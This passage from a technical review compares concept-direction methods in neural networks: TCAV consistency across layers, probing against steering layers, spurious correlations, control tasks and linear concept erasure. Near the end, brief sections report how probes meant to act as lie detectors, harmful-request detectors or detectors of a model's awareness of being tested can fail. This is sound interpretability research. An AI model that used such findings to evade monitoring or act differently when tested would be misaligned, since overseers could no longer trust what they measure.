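To measure how common this is, they calculated the share p of layers where a concept's score for a class was above the average score of random CAVs, using only significant scores. Their consistency score is |2(p − 0.5)|, which is 1 if all the layers fall on the same side of that average and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a six-to-two split gives 0.5.

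| | Elements | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-class pairs | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with an even split (score 0) | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Pairs with a score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

If each of the eight layers fell on either side at random, with equal probability, the mean would be about 0.27, so the layers agree far more than by chance. But an analyst who tests only one layer runs a real risk of picking one that others contradict. The measure also ignores the size of the scores, so 0.55 and 1 count as agreement.

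### Does the choice of classifier explain the disagreement?

Aslam and colleagues argue that much of the instability comes from the classifier and not the network. They compared each layer's TCAV scores with those at the penultimate layer, the last one before the class outputs. Their agreement measure is one minus the absolute difference between the two scores, averaged over concepts. They used the mean difference as the CAV and repeated the comparison with an SVM. For ResNet-50 they found:

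| Position before the penultimate layer | Faces, mean difference | Skin lesions, mean difference | ImageNet, mean difference | ImageNet, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Agreement between layers is strong on faces and skin lesions. It falls quickly on ImageNet, where the concept tested was stripes and the classes were animals such as zebras and tigers. A layer that scored 0.5 for everything would have an agreement of at least 0.5, so a value of 0.24 means the two layers mostly give opposite answers. Nicolson and colleagues saw a similar change in ResNet-50. Stripes seemed to support "tiger" and "leopard" near the end of the network, but the classes appeared insensitive to stripes at earlier layers. The CAVs were more than 96%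 accurate at every layer tested. The two papers reach different overall conclusions, but both found that the result for stripes depends on the layer.

Agreement doesn't always decline steadily with distance either. In DenseNet-121, another image classifier, the layer immediately before the penultimate one had an agreement of 0.20 on faces, but the layer before that had 0.999.

The evidence that the classifier causes the variation is stronger for variation between runs. Aslam and colleagues fitted 30 CAVs for each concept and measured the standard deviation of the scores. Switching from an SVM to the mean difference reduced the standard deviation from 0.27 to 0.11 on skin lesions and from 0.13 to 0.05 on ImageNet, both in ResNet-50. In RoBERTa, a language model that they trained to detect toxic comments, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to zero, and agreement between layers rose from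 between 0.44 and 0.70 to exactly 1. But on ImageNet, the mean difference made ResNet-50's layers agree less, although each layer's score became more stable. Sampling noise from the SVM therefore can't fully explain why layers disagree.

E-TCAV uses the penultimate layer's score in place of scores from the last few layers. Computing that score takes a single dot product, which cut running time by 13 to 32% in the paper's tests. But each CAV's score at the penultimate layer is always 0 or 1, so the method can't distinguish a concept that, at an earlier layer, supports the class prediction for 60% of the class's images from one that supports it for all of them.

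For ImageNet, Aslam and colleagues recommend the SVM because it gives higher agreement. This is a doubtful reason to prefer a classifier, since the network may respond differently to stripes at different layers, in which case a method that shows the difference is better.

### Merging layers into one vector

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) goes further and builds a single "global" vector for each concept. An autoencoder, a network trained to shorten a vector and then reconstruct it, first compresses each layer's CAV to a common length. A second network learns to make the compressed CAVs of the same concept similar across layers, and different from CAVs fitted to random images. A third network combines each concept's CAVs into the global vector. The autoencoders then expand this vector back to each layer's size, and the analyst computes a TCAV score at each layer in the usual way.

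TCAV scores vary much less across layers after the vectors are combined. For dotted textures and zebras in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019, and for stripes it fell from 0.185 to 0.042. However, the network that combines the vectors is trained with a loss that includes this variance, so the drop shows that the training worked. The variance would also fall if the layers had no common feature and the method had found vectors that happened to give similar scores.

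A second term in the loss keeps the expanded vectors close to the CAVs from the earlier steps. He et al. also give evidence that doesn't come directly from the loss. Heat maps for stripes focused more tightly on the zebra's body. When they altered the dotted images to resemble striped ones at one layer, the ordinary score there rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score from the merged vector rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. We would expect this if merging recovered something the layers share, but a score that responds weakly to everything would also have changed little.

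The merged scores aren't consistently higher for the relevant concept. In ResNet50V2, stripes and zigzags both averaged 0.597 for zebras after merging, and in MobileNetV2 zigzags scored higher than stripes, at 0.628 against 0.600. He and colleagues have shown that they can impose agreement across layers, but it remains uncertain whether they have recovered a shared feature. A better test would use quantities that the loss leaves out. For example, one could edit stripes into photographs and check whether the merged vector predicts the change in activation at every layer better than the separate CAVs do. One could also run the whole procedure on sets of random images. If the random sets' scores became equally stable, stability would not be evidence about the concept.

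### Where language models are readable and where they respond

Researchers who steer language models often pick the layer where a probe is most accurate. Recent layer sweeps suggest that this is unreliable.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a logistic probe on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but adding the mean difference at early layers had no effect on the model's answers. Steering worked mostly at layers where the "logit lens" gave the right answer. The logit lens takes an activation from an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the final activation into scores for each possible next word. This is possible only because the residual stream has the same coordinates at every layer. For five kinds of question, including arithmetic and capitals, the lens was never right in layers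 0 to 15, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

Steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy produced at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of the five kinds of question. For geography it produced only 0.1%, because lens accuracy peaked at layer 25 and steering worked best at layer 22. In a separate demonstration, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while steering at the middle layer changed nothing.

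In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared the best layers for reading emotion with the best layers for steering it in three models that take text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions, then added emotion directions at one layer at a time and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the generated text.

| Model | Layers | Probe most accurate at | Steering strongest at | Correlation across layers |
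|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Probe accuracy and steering strength peak 7 to 10 layers apart, but the gap in Qwen matters less than its size suggests. Qwen's probe had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, where steering was strongest, so choosing the earliest layer with nearly the best accuracy would have worked well. This rule fails for MiniCPM, whose probe peaked early. The MiniCPM result is also less certain, because steering the model towards joy at four layers at once had no clear effect.

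Wang and colleagues report that steering in the middle of Qwen is 26 times stronger than steering at the layer with the best probe. However, they steered four layers together in the middle and only one at the best-probe layer. When one layer is steered in each case, the ratio is about 7 (0.152 against 0.021), but it is very imprecise because neither effect is clearly different from zero.

The two papers report different relationships between the logit lens and steering. In Billa's experiments, steering worked once the answer was readable with the lens. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Qwen, steering worked best around layer 20, before the emotion word entered the lens's top 50 candidates at layer 23, and had almost no effect in the last three layers. The results probably differ largely because the researchers measured different outcomes. Billa measured the probability of one particular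 next word, which adding the direction at a late layer can raise directly, while Wang and colleagues measured the tone of a passage of up to 80 tokens, which depends on many word choices.

The best layer also depends on which tokens the analyst changes. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-Next, a language model that describes images. Probes could read an image's class from its image tokens throughout the model, but steering those tokens worked best in the early to middle layers. Setting all the image tokens to zero after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the descriptions. By then the model had apparently copied the information it used to the text tokens, and it no longer used what probes could still read from the image tokens. Coherence is an imperfect measure because a fluent description of the wrong object would also score well, but the weak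 effect of steering at later layers supports the same explanation.

A failed intervention at one layer may also be weak evidence about the concept. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 for its probe accuracy and found that steering with the probe's weights at a single layer didn't change the model's behaviour. The effect appeared at that layer but faded within a few more. When a range of layers was steered, the effect lasted to the output.

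The best layer for steering also depends on the strength used. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested how well directions could force Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. With the mean difference, a strength of 1 was enough at early layers, while a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. Strong steering badly damaged the text at early layers but not at late ones. A sweep over layers at a fixed strength would therefore favour early layers if the strength were 1 and later layers if it were 5.

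### Choosing and reporting layers

The right layer depends on what the direction is for. To detect a concept, the analyst can choose the layer where the direction is most accurate on validation data. If several layers are almost equally accurate, the analyst should report that, because which one scores highest may be due to chance in the sample.

For TCAV, Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs at several layers. They mostly used layers near the output, kept those where the CAV was at least 90% accurate, and left out any layer followed only by an affine map. Kim and colleagues think scores near the output reflect a more direct influence on the prediction, so a difference between early and late layers may reflect a real property of the network. Reporting only the most favourable layer would hide that difference and exaggerate the evidence. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level,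 the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Tests on layers of the same network aren't independent, so the chance is lower, but the analyst still needs to correct for the number of layers tested.

For steering, the layer sweep should measure the effect of the intervention at several strengths and compare it with the effect of a random direction of the same size. The logit lens can narrow the search when the target is a single word. Changing the layer is unlikely to make a probe's direction the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the probe's direction differed from the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

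A useful report lists every layer tested, the token positions, the probe's accuracy and the measured effect at each. If the direction for stripes raises the output for "zebra" at eight layers and lowers it at the ninth, the report should include all nine results, because an average would hide the ninth, which needs explaining.

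## Does an accurate separator capture the intended concept?

A probe can classify new examples well by detecting something that usually accompanies the concept. In an invented example, a layer has two numbers, one that responds to horses and one that responds to grass. In the photographs used to fit the probe, the horse number averages 1 with a horse and 0 without. The grass number averages 2 with a horse and 0 without, because most of the horses stand in fields. Within each class, the two numbers are uncorrelated and normally distributed with variance 1. The best linear classifier has weights (1, 2), so it gives the grass number twice the weight of the horse number.

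This probe is right for 87% of photographs, and a probe that used only the horse number would be right for 69%. The training loss depends only on how well the scores predict the labels, so the fitted probe relies more on grass than on horses. If grass becomes equally common in photographs with and without horses, the probe's accuracy falls to 59%, while the horse-only probe stays at 69%.

### Probes trained on false positives

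Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how accurate a probe could be if its training set contained no examples of the concept at all. They started from their 148 object probes on ResNet-50. For "horse", the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as horses.
3. Train a new probe to separate these 50 false positives from the 50 negatives in step 1.
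4. Test both probes on the same 100 images with horses and 100 without.

The probes trained on false positives averaged 74% accuracy over the 148 concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The mean cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was 0.62, an angle of about 52 degrees. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

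The result shows that a probe can be fairly accurate when trained without examples of the concept, but this could happen even if the probe's direction matched the concept perfectly. Suppose a layer has a single number that responds only to horses, averaging 2 for horses and 0 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1. A probe with its boundary at 1 identifies horses with 84% accuracy. Its false positives are the 16% of negatives that noise pushes above 1, and they average about 1.5. A second probe, trained to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives with its boundary halfway between their averages, has the same direction as the first and identifies horses with 83% accuracy.

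The high cosine similarity is partly built into the procedure, because images selected for high scores along a direction will differ from other images along that direction, whatever it represents. Some false positives may also share real parts of the concept, since cows have legs and hooves too.

Other evidence from the same paper points more clearly to background features. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated images that score highly along the direction for "car", and these showed road and vegetation. Both became much less prominent when the researchers subtracted the component along the false-positive direction.

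### Measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three alternatives to ordinary accuracy:

- Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds they replaced with random images that don't contain the concept.
- The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline. At each place in the activation grid, they multiply the activations by the probe's weights, add up the results and include an equal share of the offset. They then keep only the positive totals.
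- Augmentation robustness tests changes that should leave the concept alone, such as flipping the image or replacing its background. If the activation changes by Δh, the score is 1 minus the average of |v·Δh|/‖Δh‖, where v is the unit concept direction.

They also tried other ways of fitting the direction. A "segmentation probe" learns to predict whether the object covers each place in the grid. Pooled probes use the same weights at every place. A mixed probe averages the logistic and segmentation directions.

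| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Background robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 83% | 55% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 80% | 54% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 63% | 59% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Logistic, pooled | 85% | 57% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 73% | 61% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, pooled | 85% | 59% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The paper's strongest evidence of misalignment is that the logistic probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the drop may come from objects looking unnatural on pasted backgrounds. But the segmentation probe lost only 4 points, so the new backgrounds didn't erase all the evidence about the object. Pooling raised both kinds of accuracy for the logistic probe, and mixing raised hard accuracy further without lowering ordinary accuracy.

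The robustness scores are harder to interpret, because a direction can be very robust without representing anything. A random direction in this layer's 100,352 dimensions would score about 0.997, better than any of the fitted directions on background changes, because it would be almost perpendicular to any given change in the activation. Segmentation scores also need a baseline, since evidence spread evenly over the image would get a score equal to the fraction of the image that the object covers.

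More training examples improved hard accuracy for logistic and segmentation probes, but not for the mean difference, which can't subtract a correlated feature such as grass.

The directions still partly captured their concepts. On photographs of dogs, a small step along the "dog" direction raised the probability of a dog breed about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most of the network's other classes. There was no clear difference in several late layers, although probes are usually most accurate in late layers.

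### Red triangles

Correlations in a network's own training data can also mix concepts together. Nicolson and colleagues call the direction for one concept entangled with another if all the other concept's examples score higher along it than that concept's negatives do. They studied this with three networks, each trained on a different version of Elements, their set of computer-generated shapes:

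- In version 1, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
- In version 2, triangles were the only red shapes, but triangles could also have other colours.
- In version 3, every red shape was a triangle and every triangle was red.

The directions for "red" and "triangle" had zero or negative similarity in version 1 and a small positive similarity in version 2. In version 3, they were almost as similar as two directions fitted for the same concept.

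Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles" in the first two versions. An image belongs to this class if it contains a striped triangle of any colour. In version 1, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In version 2, "red" had a high score too. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so its classifications evidently didn't depend on the triangles being red.

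The high score for "red" could arise in the same way as the brightness probe's false effect in the first section. Suppose the two axes represent red and triangle, the gradient of the class output is (0, 1), and the fitted direction for red is (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity along the fitted direction is 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, although it would be zero along the true red axis, (1, 0).

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red. This is likely but not certain, because red is a reliable sign of a triangle in version 2, so the network could treat it as extra evidence without making mistakes. Version 2 contains no red striped squares, which would be a better test because a network that uses red might mistake them for striped triangles. The probe's examples may also have contributed to the entanglement, since any red example drawn from version 2 contains a triangle.

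Subtracting the triangle component from the red direction works if the triangle direction is clean. With a triangle direction of (0, 1), the red direction (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.8, 0), and the sensitivity drops to zero. But the triangle direction comes from the same kind of data and may contain some red. If it is (0.6, 0.8), its dot product with the red direction is 0.96, and the subtraction leaves (0.224, −0.168). Scaled to length one, this is (0.8, −0.6), with a sensitivity of −0.6, so the false effect is as large as before but negative instead of positive.

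### Position in the image

When an analyst flattens an activation grid into one vector, the fitted direction can also represent where the concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues check for this by reshaping the CAV into a grid and measuring the length of the vector at each position. When their striped examples had stripes only on the left, the vectors were long on the left and close to zero elsewhere. When the stripes were all over the image, the lengths were even on average, although individual CAVs could still have longer vectors at some positions.

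They used this dependence to test a network that recognised "striped triangles on the left". TCAV scores were high for stripes and triangles on the left, but scores for stripes and triangles on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random CAVs. A single direction for stripes anywhere in the image would not have shown this difference.

A probe can also rely on position as an unwanted shortcut. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes for "building" often gave weight to one of the image's upper corners, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Pooled probes did this much less.

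### Control tasks

Language researchers had earlier worried that a probe might be learning the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels don't depend on the sentence's meaning or grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

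| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The nonlinear probe was 0.1 points more accurate, but it was also much better at memorising. Accuracy is slightly higher on layer 1 than on layer 2, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because words are easier to identify there. They also tested an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on layer 2, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

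Low selectivity can result from the activations and not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By this measure, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for the control task. Activations do identify words, so control accuracy depends partly on how clearly they identify them.

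A probe can also have high selectivity without being aligned with the intended concept. If we gave the photographs in the horse example random labels, no probe could predict the labels of new photographs, and control accuracy would be 50%, so the probe that mostly detects grass would have a selectivity of 37 points. Selectivity also doesn't measure whether a model uses a concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracked 12 linguistic properties while two language models were training. For several of them, probe performance rose to a plateau, while the training loss's sensitivity to the probe's directions peaked and then fell.

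A control can test whether a probe's accuracy comes from a specific correlate of the intended concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation copied from a chain of reasoning would let a model recover the answer. Activations from earlier in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The control shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so position alone doesn't explain their performance, though other correlates still could.

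### When the data change

A more direct test is to break the correlation and measure the probe again. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with directions for grammatical number in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*. Their examples had singular or plural subjects, with a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits") or without one ("The boy"). In the training data, 95% of plural examples had a relative clause, but only 5% of singular examples did. The test data kept, removed or reversed this association.

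The table shows accuracy for Gemma-2B. The top row is what a probe would score if it detected only relative clauses.

| Direction | Association kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clauses only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Logistic regression | 92.5% | 51.2% | 9.2% |
| Mean difference | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Shared direction | 94.3% | 82.0% | 68.5% |

The logistic and mean-difference probes behaved almost exactly like detectors of relative clauses. Three existing methods that penalise uneven performance across the two sentence types did little better, reaching at most 11% accuracy on the reversed data.

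The shared direction comes from a method that Karlekar and colleagues call CARE. It fits one vector for all the sentences, plus a perpendicular correction for each sentence type. The corrections can absorb whatever is specific to a type, leaving the shared vector with what the types have in common. Adding the corrections back lowered accuracy on the reversed data from 68.5% to 12.8%. In GPT-2, however, the corrections raised accuracy slightly. According to Karlekar and colleagues, a direction may fail on new data either because it contains a spurious feature or because the model encodes the same concept differently in different contexts. Discarding the corrections helps with spurious features but can also remove part of the concept.

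A 95% association is extreme, so these figures don't show how badly probes fail on ordinary data. Truth probes offer a more natural example. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A direction that tracked whether the city belongs to the named country, regardless of the "not", would produce this pattern.

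In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data also worked on negated statements. At layer 25, a probe trained on simple sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the factual statements, which is good evidence that it had captured more than a fact about cities. However, it did much worse on sums with two or three operations. A probe trained on statements about two cities reached only 0.57 on statements that required counting over five. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the labels were partly decodable, but along a different direction.

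A direction that stays accurate after one change to the inputs can become inaccurate after another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B using correct and incorrect answers to yes/no questions. The direction cleanly separated correct from incorrect answers to held-out questions. But when the questions followed a short conversation in which the user declared it "opposite day" and the assistant gave reversed answers, incorrect answers scored higher than correct ones.

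Lampinen and colleagues refitted the direction with opposite-day examples in the training set, so that it worked in both settings. Then they replayed conversations in which an assistant claimed to be conscious or described itself as a god. Answers to basic science questions mostly stayed in place along the direction, but answers to questions about the conversation's topic moved to the opposite side. The direction may represent what the assistant would say in its current role, which usually matches the facts. Or it may represent factuality, and the conversation changes what the model represents as factual. In either case, someone using the probe as a lie detector would get the wrong result for answers about the conversation's topic.

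*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in one set of models, then applied them to models later built from those. The probes' ability to rank harmful requests above harmless ones barely changed, even though the best direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But on a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

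A direction's stability across tasks can also give false confidence, because the direction may still depend on the prompts' wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, fitted directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested, using prompts that announced a test and prompts that resembled ordinary use. Directions fitted on separate halves of the tasks with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but directions fitted on the same tasks with different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. The wording also determined whether larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more or less aware of testing than smaller ones.

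*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a dataset for distinguishing a direction that tracks awareness of testing from one that tracks only prompt format. Its four kinds of prompt combine each purpose (testing or ordinary use) with each format (exam-style or casual). A direction for awareness of testing should separate the two purposes within each format. If the direction responds only to format, it will score exam-style prompts highly whatever their purpose.

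### Concepts that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can also fail on a concept that the layer does encode. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, consider a network that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose one of its layers places them at the corners of a square:

| | h₁ = −1 | h₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h₂ = 1 | Cow | Tiger |
| h₂ = −1 | Zebra | Lion |

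A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can recognise all four. But no line separates the striped animals, tigers and zebras, from the plain ones. With equal numbers of each animal, the best linear probe is right 75% of the time. The mean difference gives no direction, because both groups average (0, 0).

Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept as a region instead of a direction. They measure how close an activation h is to the examples using a kernel, a function κ that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. The concept density is

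ρ(h) = average of κ(h, concept example) − average of κ(h, negative example)

With κ(h, h′) = e^(−‖h − h′‖²) and one example of each animal, an activation at (0.9, 0.8) has a kernel value of 0.95 with the tiger and less than 0.04 with each of the others. Its density is about 0.44, and this positive value classifies it as striped, even though the zebra is at the opposite corner of the square. In practice, they fit a kernel SVM, which gives a similar curved boundary and stores only some of the examples.

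"Concept Activation Regions" compared curved and linear concept boundaries in networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. The curved boundaries were substantially more accurate on held-out examples, especially in later layers. The paper also defined a TCAR score, the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the concept's region, and compared it with the share of the class that has the concept according to human annotations. The correlations were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. For TCAV scores, which use linear concept directions, they were 0.60 for digits, 0.74 for heartbeats and 0.52 for birds.

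This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAV scores aren't designed to measure how often a concept occurs. If every image in a class has a concept, the TCAR score should be 1 even if the concept doesn't affect the network's output. The results are good evidence that the concepts can be decoded with a curved boundary, and that a concept may be present even when a linear probe detects it poorly.

The standard objection is that a more powerful probe may itself compute the concept. Hewitt and Liang point out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from them. In the animal example, a kernel classifier can recognise the four clusters and learn that two of them are striped, even if the network has never represented stripes as a feature shared by tigers and zebras. Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments may have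 the same problem because they used concepts with clear links to the classes, and a probe that can identify a digit can also learn which digits contain loops.

A control task would reveal this problem in the animal example. If we label the four animals at random, a kernel classifier can learn any grouping of the clusters as accurately as it learns striped against plain, so its selectivity is zero. We could also test the region on a striped species absent from the probe's training set. If striped hyenas fall outside the region, it represents tigers and zebras rather than stripes in general.

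## What happens when the direction is removed?

If a network uses a concept to produce its output, deleting the concept from its activations should change that output. For example, a language model that uses parts of speech to predict words should predict worse without them. But the output may stay the same even if the network uses the concept, because the deletion missed part of it or the network holds a second copy. The output may also change only because the deletion damaged something else.

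### Projecting out one direction

The simplest deletion is a projection. For a unit vector v, we replace each activation h with

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Removing the unit vector v from an activation h gives h′ = h − (v·h)v, which has no component along v and is otherwise unchanged. A probe with weights along v now gives every example the same score, but a different probe may still detect the concept.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the class averages differ only in h₁, by 2, and the best classifier, with weights (1, −0.8), has an AUROC of 0.99. If we project out the classifier's direction, only the sum 0.8h₁ + h₂ remains. Its class averages are 1.6 apart and its standard deviation within each class is 1.71, so a new probe has an AUROC of about 0.75. If we instead project out the mean difference, (1, 0), only h₂ remains. It has the same distribution in both classes, so the AUROC falls to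 0.5.

This matters when testing whether the network uses the direction. The table shows how far apart the two classes are, on average, for three possible outputs of the network.

| Output | Before removal | After removing (1, −0.8) | After removing (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8h₁ + h₂ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| h₁ | 2 | 0.78 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

The first output depends on the concept, but removing the classifier's direction doesn't change it, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the concept. Removing the same direction makes the third output depend on the concept, although it didn't before.

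### Removing everything a linear classifier can read

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) deal with leftover information by repeating the projection. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, projects out its direction, trains a new classifier on what is left, and continues until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label. They applied it to word vectors to remove the difference between words with male and female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%.

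In the two-coordinate example, the second round would find and delete the direction that the first left behind. Every activation would then be (0, 0). This would remove the concept, but it would also remove h₂, which carried no information about the concept on its own.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved an exact condition for linear erasure in *LEACE*. No linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss (such as logistic, hinge or squared loss), if and only if all the classes have the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because a convex loss averaged over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average score. If the classes have the same average activation, any linear predictor gives them the same average score, so it does no better than a constant predictor that always outputs that score.

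Removing the mean difference is therefore enough for two classes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one such projection protected word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) goes a step further. Among all the linear edits that make the class averages equal, with a constant shift allowed, it picks the one that moves activations the least in mean squared distance. For two classes, the formula reduces to

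h′ = h − [u·(h − μ) / u·m] m, with u = Σₓ⁻¹m

where m is the mean difference, μ is the average of all the activations, and Σₓ is their covariance. In the terms that Haufe and colleagues used, LEACE measures the concept with a filter, u, and subtracts it along the pattern, m. In our example, u is proportional to (1, −0.8), and the result is (0.8h₂, h₂). Projecting out the mean difference gives (0, h₂), which also discards the part of h₁ that h₂ predicts. The mean squared change is 1.36 for LEACE and 2 for the projection.

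*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out a limit to the guarantee. A linear score can have the same average for concept and negative examples and still have an AUROC other than 0.5. Suppose every concept example scores 0, while negative examples score −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but a concept example outscores a negative example two-thirds of the time, so the AUROC is 0.67.

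Nonlinear classifiers can also recover information that linear ones miss. After the 35 rounds of INLP, a small nonlinear network still identified the gender association of 85.0% of words. In the previous section's example of four animals at the corners of a square, the striped and plain animals both average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. A network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they could still separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

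### Amnesic probing

In their 2020 paper *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned removal into a general test of what a model uses. They studied BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, and chose six grammatical and semantic properties that probes can predict well. For each property, they applied INLP to BERT's final activations, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured how accurately it predicted them. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

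The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it was predicting. With no directions removed, BERT was right about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
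| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that probes can decode but this part of the model doesn't appear to use. The probe identified phrase starts 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing the property slightly improved word prediction.

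Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and how much word-prediction accuracy fell when the property was removed (p = 0.871). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six properties a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The number of directions removed also varied from 22 to 738 across properties, so the accuracy losses aren't directly comparable.

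INLP had its largest effect on grammatical role, where it lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing random directions lowered it by 82. Both removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, leaving only 30, so the drop is little evidence of whether BERT uses grammatical roles. The evidence is much better for coarse part of speech, where INLP lowered accuracy by 32 points and random removal by only about 4.

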